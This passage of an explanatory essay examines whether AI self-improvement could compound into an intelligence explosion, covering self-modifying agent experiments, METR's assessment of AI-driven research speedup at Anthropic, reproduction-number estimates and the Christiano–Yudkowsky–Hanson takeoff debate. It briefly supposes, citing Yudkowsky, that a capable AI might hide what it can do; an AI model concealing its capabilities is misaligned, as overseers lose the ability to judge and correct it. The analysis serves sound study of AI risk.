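Later systems have mostly changed how the search works. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well all its descendants perform. This makes sense because an agent that codes well may still be bad at producing better agents. In the original machine, agents couldn't change the human-written procedure that generates instructions for self-modification. The agents in *Hyperagents* (2026) can edit this procedure too, so they can improve the way they improve. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which refines its exploration strategies while the underlying coding agent stays the same.

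*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares two language models with similar coding ability, one larger and specialised in coding, the other better at reasoning. The better reasoner produced stronger self-improving agents, probably because an agent has to work out why it failed before it can fix the cause. As in the Countdown experiment, size alone was a poor predictor of how much a system could improve.

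### Where harm turns into benefit

The best evidence for a threshold is that attempts at self-improvement have helped stronger models and harmed weaker ones. GPT-4 improved its improver, while two weaker models made theirs worse. Very small models have changed their own correct answers to wrong ones in cases where larger models benefited from feedback. Feng and colleagues prove that a sharp threshold exists in an idealised case. But the threshold varies with the task and the quality of the outside checks, so these results aren't evidence of a single level of intelligence at which self-improvement starts to work.

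Other results show gradual change rather than a threshold. The relative gap between generating and verifying rises with training compute, and accuracy rose with the quality of the checker once data was limited. Both models that played Countdown improved, but by different amounts.

None of these experiments shows open-ended compounding. When researchers tracked a model grading itself over repeated rounds, the gains ran out quickly. Zhang and colleagues take the general pattern of stalling as a sign that current systems are below a threshold. That is possible, but progress would also stall without a threshold if each loop used up the improvements it could reach.

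Each of these loops also changes only part of the system. The self-rewriting agents couldn't change their language model, and the models that trained on their own answers couldn't change the training method. If each model helped to design and train the next, the gains might compound even though they don't in these loops.

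## Is AI research now below or above the point where gains compound?

The self-improvement experiments kept either the language model or its training method fixed. AI companies run a wider loop in which each model helps build the next. By late 2026, they and outside evaluators had published enough about this loop for rough estimates.

People arguing about these figures often mix up how much of the work AI does, how fast progress is, and whether each gain leads to a larger one. If AI does more of the work every year but research gets harder just as quickly, progress stays at its old pace. Progress can also speed up without compounding, for example when a company hires more researchers.

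### How much of the work AI does

*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

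Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked how eight times as much code would affect research output. If each line is as good and as concise as before, a researcher's output more than doubles in every standard economic model he tried. For example, if 1 per cent more code yields a third of a per cent more research, eight times as much code yields about twice as much research. The result depends heavily on the quality of the code, and Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

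Anthropic's automation index also tracks the share of its research and development that AI does with only light human supervision. Stan reports that it rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. These are Anthropic's own figures, and its models did the rating. If people no longer spent any time on that 26 per cent, research would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed in this way, AI would have to do half of the work. AI also helps people with the rest, so its total effect could be larger than the index captures.

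OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish, while people still set the priorities. Its target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, gives GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for AI self-improvement, which no model OpenAI had previously released had reached. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the rating and describes the five tests behind it. In one, the model has to work out why an OpenAI research experiment failed. In another, it has to reduce the time needed to train a small language model. Thezvi calls the improvement on this second test "a huge jump", and he takes it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from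 little help with a task to a lot. However, the jump concerns a narrow skill, and a model could earn a High rating whether the self-improvement loop's reproduction number was 0.5, below the point where gains compound, or 1.5, above it.

Well-defined tasks also leave out the part of research that is hardest to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested this part by giving AI agents unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. These two cases show that AI can do all of a project's engineering and still not produce research that experts accept. However, two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and more capable models have come out since.

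### How much faster progress has become

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. A factor of 2 matters because of a commitment in the company's safety policy. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, Anthropic counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it meets two conditions:

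1. Overall capabilities improve twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The private version of the August report was less certain. Its central estimate, Brinsa reports, was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

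METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into a single number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this number had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier pace, that year's progress would have taken roughly two years.

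The interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes one way of analysing the data. METR's own range for the true speedup is 1.3 to 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) lists two more of METR's reservations. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

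The fall to 1.4 suggests that Anthropic may partly have been catching up. thezvi notes that it used to trail OpenAI on the original index, but the two companies' leading models later scored about the same. The evidence for a doubling comes only from Anthropic. OpenAI has its own version of the index, but it had too few data points for thezvi to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra was on the earlier trend or above it.

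METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez writes that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though it considers this figure very uncertain. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

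Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls, those who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates very little weight. METR (2026) reports that people in earlier research overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

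Even if a reported speedup of 12 times is accurate for some tasks, the company's research as a whole may be only about twice as fast. That would happen if AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. People answering such a poll may be thinking of the tasks that AI helps with most.

### The return to software research

Economists test whether software gains would compound on fixed hardware by checking whether r, the number of software doublings for each doubling of total research, is above 1. The test assumes that AI does all the research. Since AI doesn't do that now, researchers estimate r from years in which people did the work.

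Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved, in several areas of machine learning and computer science, with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. If efficiency doubles every year and the number of researchers grows by 50 per cent a year, efficiency doubles 1.7 times in the 1.7 years it takes the number of researchers to double, so r is 1.7. Eth and Davidson find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1. Epoch AI's researchers got estimates above 1 for some kinds of software and below 1 for others, including chess programs.

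These estimates are sensitive to measurement error. If efficiency in the example doubled every 16 months and the number of researchers grew by 75 per cent a year, r would be 0.93 instead of 1.7. Errors of this size are easy to make, because nobody has a complete count of the people who contributed to an advance, and those people differ in skill.

The number of researchers also leaves out the computing power they used for experiments. Suppose that computing power tripled every year and mattered as much as the researchers did. The combined input then grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year, and efficiency doubled only 0.92 times for each doubling of this input. On fixed hardware, AI can multiply the researchers but not the computing power, so only half of the input can grow and r is half of 0.92, or 0.46. The same record of progress can therefore suggest either an explosion or gains that quickly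 die out, depending on how much of the progress we attribute to computing power.

### Would a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

The last example assumed that researchers can partly make up for a lack of computing power. How far they can do so is one of the main points in dispute. A common formula for the output of research is

output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is research labour, C is the computing power for experiments, and both start at 1. The number ρ determines how well one can replace the other. If ρ is positive, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If ρ is negative, they are complements, and the scarcer one sets a limit. The table shows what happens when labour grows and computing power stays at 1.

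| Research labour (L) | Output if ρ = ½ (substitutes) | Output if ρ = −1 (complements) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 2.00 |

If labour and computing power are complements to this degree, a company with 10,000 times as many AI researchers does only twice as much research. If they are substitutes, the extra researchers remain useful.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case is closer to the truth by fitting two models of research to data from leading AI companies. In the basic model, labour and computing power were substitutes. In the other, which allowed for the growing size of the best AI systems, the two were complements. Size matters because some ideas work on small AI models but fail on large ones. If a company has ten times as much computing power but its leading AI model also needs ten times as much,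 it can't run any more full-size experiments than before.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many experiments of a given kind. This is a good answer if small experiments are informative or researchers can keep testing on models of the same size, but a weaker one if companies use every efficiency gain to build larger models and only tests on those models are informative.

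METR's findings do not settle the matter. At Anthropic, progress seems to have roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, so hardware can't have been a strict limit on everything. But output also nearly doubles in the right-hand column before it reaches the ceiling. Seeing whether much more AI labour leads to a further doubling would distinguish the two cases. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, Infobae reports that METR's understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and that METR isn't confident in this conclusion.

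### From a faster pace to a reproduction number

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the loops in AI research were "not currently strong enough" for growth to accelerate by itself, but were getting stronger. Their test multiplies the return to research by the elasticities of the other two links in the loop. If the return to research is 1.7, as in the example above, the other two must multiply to at least 0.59, which means that 1 per cent more efficient algorithms must lead to at least 0.59 per cent more research effort. AI that does most of the coding but can't choose good experiments could easily fall short of that threshold.

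Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, is more sceptical. He argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with other technologies, but only because companies put in exponentially more resources. He also suggests that the field may need better AI just to keep up its present pace, because research keeps getting harder.

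The METR figures offer a way to test this, although they appeared after Naam's essay. If strength means the reproduction number, he puts it between 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose that Anthropic's research input, meaning people and computing power combined, used to triple every year while progress stayed level. A rough calculation then goes like this:

1. Since it took three times the input to make the same progress each year, every year's worth of progress must have made research three times as hard.
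2. In the year to October 2026, the company made two years' worth of progress, which made research nine times as hard.
3. Research input tripled as usual. On its own, this would have left progress at a third of its old pace.
4. Progress ran at twice the old pace instead, so something else made research six times as productive. Suppose that this was AI.
5. The reproduction number compares AI's help with the rise in difficulty, both as proportional changes. It is ln 6 / ln 9, or 0.82.

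The result depends on how fast research input had been growing and on how much progress has sped up. The columns below use three values: the estimate that includes other companies' models, METR's central estimate, and the top of METR's range.

| Earlier growth in research input per year | Pace × 1.4 | Pace × 2 | Pace × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.5 | 0.88 | 1.35 | 1.57 |
| × 2 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
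| × 3 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| × 5 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

We therefore can't tell from faster progress alone whether the loop is above 1. The pace of progress could double with the loop well below 1 if research is getting harder quickly and the company keeps adding people and hardware. If research is getting harder slowly, the same doubling implies compounding.

These figures are probably too high, because they rest on the assumption that AI caused the entire acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80 per cent of it. That fits a case where other changes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times its old level, and in that case the 0.82 drops to about 0.63. The figures also depend on the scale of the index, since progress that doubles on one scale may not double on another. And some of the company's progress came from ideas it picked up elsewhere.

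Most values in the table are still well above Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2, which fits only if the acceleration was close to the lowest of METR's figures or if AI caused little of it. But his scepticism is still plausible, because most of the more cautious readings stay below 1. The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how long it will last. If a loop's reproduction number started at 0.15 and doubled every year, it would pass 1 in less than three years. It could do so sooner if AI took over the last human steps in research, since each additional percentage point of automation matters more as fewer human steps remain. Naam warns that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI, and he asks for better data.

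### A step or a curve?

Cotra points out in a subtitle that *if* the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It isn't yet clear that the pace is still rising. On the graph Rodriguez describes, the line becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. That description fits two straight lines with a bend between them as well as it fits a curve that keeps getting steeper.

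If the doubling was a single step and the pace has been level since, the reproduction number is lower than in the table. Suppose again that research got nine times as hard during the year and that research input tripled. To keep the new pace level, AI only had to make research three times as productive over the year, which gives a reproduction number of ln 3 / ln 9, or 0.5. The result is the same for any earlier growth in research input. AI's help would then be growing fast enough to maintain the higher pace with ordinary growth in resources, but too slowly for gains to compound by themselves.

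thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could make a case for a single step, at the release of Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate otherwise. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. They raise the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9, so progress has at least continued beyond that step. But METR had only three recent internal models to add, and a few points can't distinguish a new constant speed from one that keeps rising. The next year should be more informative. A level pace would mean another two years' worth of progress in 12 months, whereas a second doubling would mean about four.

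Some people closer to the data expect further acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He takes METR to have concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could, by default, accelerate further. Anthropic stated in its stock market prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of speed, and Cotra thinks it already has. By the calculation above, however, a company could pass that threshold with a reproduction number anywhere from about 0.5 to well over 1.

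### What could start an explosion or block one

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a joint warning through a programme at the University of Cambridge. They include Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that AI systems able to automate AI research could set off an intelligence explosion that compresses years of progress into months or less. Stan reports that, according to some tentative extrapolations they cite, AI could by mid-2028 automate research projects that take months. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level in research, a single company could run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers.

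A workforce of that size would make research much faster with enough computing power. But unless it improved AI faster than research got harder, there would be one very large burst of progress and then a slowdown.

The authors say that an explosion is far from certain. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, lists four things that they think could prevent one, and each affects a different part of the loop:

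- Limits on computing power could mean that additional AI researchers have too few experiments to learn from.
- Parts of research could prove hard to automate, so that AI's contributions wait for people.
- Diminishing returns could make each advance harder to find than AI's help can offset.
- Long training runs could stretch out each round of the loop.

Gains could still compound if training runs were long, but people would have time to react. If the reproduction number were 1.2 and each round took a year, gains would take almost four years to double in size. The warning's claim that "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins therefore depends on short rounds as well as on compounding.

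### What would have to be measured

Burtsev argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a loop is above 1. He lists what researchers would have to measure instead, and a company could measure much of it with the records and models it already has:

- To find out how much better AI raises research productivity, it could randomly give similar teams either its newest model or an older one, with the same computing power, and compare what they achieve.
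- To find out how much of this benefit survives, it could follow AI's proposed changes through testing and review and count those that end up in the next model.
- To find out how fast research gets harder, it could give one fixed AI system the same budget to improve each of several successive models. If the gains shrink from one model to the next, difficulty is rising.
- To find out how long a round takes, it could record the time between an improvement in a model and the first successor that benefits from it.
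- To find out how much improvements spread, several companies could compare when each of them adopted the same advance.

Suppose a new model makes research 30 per cent more productive than it was with the previous model, after losses in testing and review, but the advance also makes the next one harder, which cuts productivity by 40 per cent. The reproduction number is then ln 1.3 / ln (1/0.6), or about 0.5. If the next model adds 50 per cent, with the same 40 per cent loss, the number rises to 0.8. A series like this would show the loop approaching its threshold before the speed of progress looked unusual.

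There are commercial and safety arguments for companies keeping such figures private. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions, saying that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing.

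## Could improvement be gradual all the way?

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano predicted that AI would help AI research slightly at first, then noticeably, and only later enormously. He saw no level of capability at which the help would suddenly start to matter. On this view, improvement may become extremely fast, but people can watch it build up.

### Mediocre improvers before great ones

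Christiano starts from the idea that whenever people can build something impressive, they could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, this usually holds because most technologies combine many smaller inventions and work tolerably well without a few of them. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows. By the 15th century, guns did more damage and were easier to use, but they were still slower to fire and less accurate. If AI develops the same way, a system that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it.

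Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff is whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expects that it will, and puts the chance of a fast takeoff, in which it doesn't, at about one in three. World output now doubles about every 25 years. If each doubling took half as long as the last, they would take 25, 12.5, 6.3, 3.1, 1.6 and 0.8 years, so growth could pass the test and still become extremely fast.

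Yudkowsky accepts that inventions have forerunners but denies that the forerunners must be useful. In his exchange with Christiano, he points out that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not planes that flew 80 per cent slower, and that no one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth as many transactions.

He also objects that feedback loops can turn small differences in design into large differences in results, and cites the "very huge gap" between a reproduction number of 0.999 and one of 1.001. Over 10,000 rounds, an initial gain of 1 grows to a total of about 1,000 at 0.999 and 22 million at 1.001. But over 100 rounds the totals are 95 and 105, so the two loops would be hard to tell apart for a long time.

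The reproduction number could also rise smoothly past 1. Suppose that each round, people contribute one unit of progress and the reproduction number, which starts at 0, goes up by 0.01.

| Round | Reproduction number | Progress per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 7 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 13 |
| 110 | 1.1 | 36 |
| 120 | 1.2 | 176 |

Both men are right about this loop. Progress speeds up visibly before the threshold, as Christiano expects. It is already 13 times as fast when the loop reaches the threshold, and nothing special happens in that round. Yudkowsky expects a small further rise in the number to have a large effect, and it does, speeding progress up by another factor of 13 in the next 20 rounds.

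How much warning people get depends on the generation time. The climb from 0.5 to 1.2 takes almost six years if a round takes a month, and ten weeks if it takes a day. Yudkowsky suggested that AI might go from mediocre to great at improving AI in a month, or even an hour. That now looks too short. If METR's best guess is right, AI has been speeding up Anthropic's research substantially for about a year. Yudkowsky could reply that systems that need this much human help aren't yet mediocre in his sense.

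A sharp takeoff would require something to raise the number a lot at once. According to Astral Codex Ten, there is no good evidence of a gap that large between today's AI and AI that can do all of the research. Interns in some laboratories probably do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for a few problems, which suggests that some levels of ability are enough for only part of the research.

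Christiano can accept that gains compound. He sees AI as another, faster step in a world economy whose growth has been speeding up for a very long time. On that view, compounding could have begun long ago, with each round of improvement taking so long that the process looked like ordinary history.

### Small inventions in many firms

Robin Hanson argued for gradual improvement based on how innovation usually happens. His 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), opens with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve one another, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to emerge strong enough to dominate most industries. Hanson accepts that tools often improve one another, but he argues that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history have had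 a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to create a set of tools that would rapidly improve. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough, the team should have advanced much faster than everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have saved it. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

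This affects how sharp improvement is, because many small steps average out. If a field needs 1,000 equally important innovations and they arrive at random over ten years, it gets about 100 a year, give or take ten. If it needs only ten, more than a third of the years have none and some have several.

Yudkowsky's counterexamples were the origin of life and the human brain, each of which let one lineage take over most of the world. Hanson agreed that our form of life seems to have wiped out all others, but he thought farming and industry had spread their benefits more evenly, mainly because information had become harder to keep secret. Yudkowsky replied that what matters most is how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work. A better text editor saves its designer some typing but doesn't make the designer any cleverer, whereas better AI could do most of the designing.

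Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about AI for that reason, and because it is a single case. Hanson's general point is stronger, but it is only an argument against one team suddenly pulling ahead. Small innovations can still compound across an industry if firms learn from one another.

### How often have technologies jumped?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for sudden jumps in past technologies. The researchers chose 38 trends in about 21 areas and calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new data point was. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 a year. At that rate, it would take 100 years to reach 800. If it has reached 800 now, after only five years, that is a jump of 95 years.

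Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress, and 15 had one equal to more than a century. The researchers also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to make a jump convincing. Twelve trends had a convincing jump of more than a century, and ten events caused all of these jumps. Nuclear weapons brought roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit of weight. Chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years, and neither did AlexNet, a neural network famous for its success at recognising images in 2012.

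Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had a convincing large jump. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper limit because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The figure also counts a jump at any point in the period they examined, which for some trends was centuries long. The average was 0.001 such jumps per trend per year, or about a 1 per cent chance in ten years. The base rate therefore depends heavily on the length of time in question.

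Whether progress looks gradual also depends on what people measure. Jumps of more than ten years occurred in 13 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships. They occurred in only two of the six that tracked how well a product did its job, and neither of those had a jump of more than a century. This supports Christiano's view that progress is smoother on measures that people are trying hard to improve, although six trends aren't many. The number of jumps can also depend on what kind of growth we expect. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships shows eleven jumps if we expect steady or exponential growth, but none if we expect growth that keeps accelerating.

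The study is also limited because it counts jumps in level, while a sharp takeoff is an abrupt rise in the *rate* of progress. For example, when the researchers treated all land speed records as a single straight line, they found no jump of more than ten years' progress. Yet around the arrival of jet-powered cars, the rate of progress rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives two main causes of jumps. Some technologies, such as the nuclear bomb, can't work until every part is in place. Others have so few people working on them that one team can make several breakthroughs in quick succession, as the Wright brothers did. Yudkowsky's favourite recent example of a jump is AlphaGo, which broke the trend in computer Go with only a small amount of new technology. Christiano replied that there had been too little interest in such work to fill in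 the steps before it, and he expected fewer such jumps once companies put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. His reply addresses jumps caused by neglect, but AI could still jump when a missing part is added. None of the technologies in the study designed its own successor, so we can't use their history to estimate how often a self-improvement loop would produce a jump.

### Does greater intelligence bring proportionate gains?

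In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers set out Good's argument as a chain of premises, each of which assumes that no disaster or deliberate restraint intervenes:

1. People will build AI as intelligent as a human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse.

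The last step relies on Chalmers's proportionality thesis. If each system can design one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as intelligent as the first system. Chalmers also considered gains that shrink and level off, but he thought larger gains were more likely, because Turing was only modestly more intelligent than an average person, yet he could design a computer when the average person could design nothing of importance.

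The example shows that a small advantage can matter a great deal at one moment, but not that the next advantage will matter as much. The computer scientist J. S. Hall adds that even if a human could create an AI of equal intelligence, and that AI could create another equal, the human need not be capable of unlimited self-improvement.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that philosophers have not supported the growth assumptions that such arguments need. His target is the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He gives five reasons for doubt, none of which has to be decisive alone:

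- So extraordinary a claim needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find.
- One slow part of a process can hold back all the others.
- Physical resources are limited.
- Huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in ability.

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from computer chips. Their capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity fell by a factor of 18 over that period. There were about 21 doublings, so each one made the next about 14 per cent harder. A fixed number of researchers would therefore progress more and more slowly. But if AI did the research and each doubling of chip capacity also doubled the number of AI researchers, effort would grow much faster than difficulty, and the gains would compound even though each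 doubling was harder than the last.

Thorstad disagrees with Bostrom about the same balance. Bostrom's example assumes that intelligence doubles every 18 months while people's effort stays constant. The rate of improvement then doubles along with intelligence, so recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve, must halve each time. If the system then takes over the work and its effort also doubles with its intelligence, the rate of improvement quadruples each time intelligence doubles. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's example.

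According to *Summary*, an account of the paper, Thorstad replies that intelligence has not grown like this. Half a century of better hardware has brought diminishing gains in intelligence, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising. His argument is stronger, because doubling computing power isn't the same as doubling intelligence. However, his conclusion also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, since the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, as with chess ratings.

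Some people defend a "hard intelligence hypothesis", which holds that each step up in intelligence takes more work than the last. An explosion could still happen if this is true. If each step takes twice as much work but makes the system three times as good at research, the steps still get quicker. Gains stop compounding only if the work required grows faster than the system's ability to do it. To rule out a capability threshold, this has to hold at every level of capability, because someone who believes in a threshold can accept that it holds below some level and claim that the reverse is true above it.

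An extreme version, in which no mind can produce anything cleverer than itself, fits poorly with the history of AI. With no change in human brains, researchers have taken AI from programs that moved simulated blocks to systems that do much of the engineering in AI research. A fixed level of intelligence has been enough for many steps of improvement.

### Slow surroundings

François Chollet's 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* argues that a better brain alone would not cause an intelligence explosion, because what a mind can achieve also depends on its body, its education and the tools and knowledge of its civilisation. Improving one part of a system leaves the others as bottlenecks. Chollet regards science as an existing self-improving system, since its discoveries make later research easier. Yet he thinks it advances at a roughly steady rate, even though the number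 of scientists and their budgets have grown exponentially.

Chollet also wrote that intelligence "is not a superpower". Yudkowsky replied that humans are surrounded by artefacts that less intelligent species could not understand. This shows that intelligence can bring great power, but people needed thousands of years of accumulated culture to gain that power, which is much of Chollet's point.

Yudkowsky has a better answer to the comparison with science. Suppose minds ran a million times as fast as ours, so that a year of thought took 31 seconds. The time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing would pass in under 21 hours. It would be strange if these minds still needed 18 months to design the next generation of chips. Human brains produced the steady progress of the past with the resources they had, and the trend could change if different brains did the research. But someone would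 still have to build the chips, so Chollet is right to expect the slow steps to limit the speed of progress. Those steps could weaken the feedback or lengthen each round of improvement, but the gains could still compound.

Similarly, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that self-improvement in current AI is real and that AI tools are abruptly changing engineering and research jobs, but argues that this does not lead to a fast takeoff.

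### Why a short run may be enough

Most of these objections are strongest against growth that continues for a very long time, but a sharp takeoff only has to last until AI is far beyond human ability. Suppose AI capability has been doubling every two years, and a new system cuts the next doubling to six months. If each of the four doublings after that takes three-quarters as long as the one before, capability rises 32-fold in about 18 months instead of ten years. Even if the loop then faded completely, the rise would still have been sharp.

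*The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* describes gains that compound only for a while, as they do during the window in Burtsev's model. The whole process could consist of many overlapping windows of this kind, one for each type of research work. Progress would look gradual if they opened at different times and sharp if many opened together.

Large gains may not need a loop. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* suggests that a system could improve itself on about 30 levels, from its hardware to its learning methods, with diminishing returns on each. If the gains multiply, a 10 per cent gain on every level makes the system about 17 times as good, and a 25 per cent gain makes it about 800 times as good.

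*Rebooting the singularity* responds to recent philosophical critics with a more modest claim than the one Thorstad attacks. It claims only that a period of rapid technological progress would follow once AI can contribute to AI research. This is easier to defend, but it no longer distinguishes the two sides, since Christiano also expects rapid progress.

### What each side would expect to see

Gradualists expect each new generation of AI to speed up research somewhat more than the last, and they expect AI to transform other industries along the way. Christiano has predicted that when AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will already be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. Threshold theorists expect AI's help with research to stay limited until it gains some missing ability. They expect a system with that ability to be far better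 at improving AI than earlier systems, though only slightly better on ordinary tests.

Economic data may not show whether Yudkowsky or Christiano is right. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay close to its trend until very late, because regulators can keep useful products off the market and a sufficiently capable AI might hide what it can do. Steady growth along the trend would therefore be weaker evidence against him than against Christiano.

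Systems with only some of the relevant skills offer a more direct test. Suppose an AI understands language, learns cumulatively and discovers new kinds of action, but is bad at managing its own thinking. Christiano would expect it to be reasonably capable, while Yudkowsky's side would expect it to be much less capable than a system with all four skills.

But the two sides expect much the same thing for most of the period before a takeoff. Both expect AI to keep improving, and to progress very rapidly once it surpasses people at every relevant skill. When Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a prediction about the next few years that they disagreed on, they took another three months to settle on how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought an early win was only slightly more likely than Christiano did.

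The doubling of pace that METR reported at Anthropic looks more like Christiano's picture, in which AI becomes a moderately good improver first. But a threshold theorist can say that today's systems are just below the critical level. Controlled comparisons between successive models would be more informative. Gains in research productivity of 30, then 35, then 40 per cent would support the gradual view, while gains of 30, 30 and 300 per cent, with the rest of the research process unchanged, would count against it.

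## Which theories of intelligence predict a threshold?

Threshold theorists think today's AI lacks some ability that would make it far better at improving AI. Whether one ability could make so much difference depends on what intelligence is. If intelligence comes from a single mechanism, a system may lack that mechanism entirely, and gaining it could make a large difference. If intelligence is a collection of thousands of skills, adding one more should rarely change much.

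### A single mechanism

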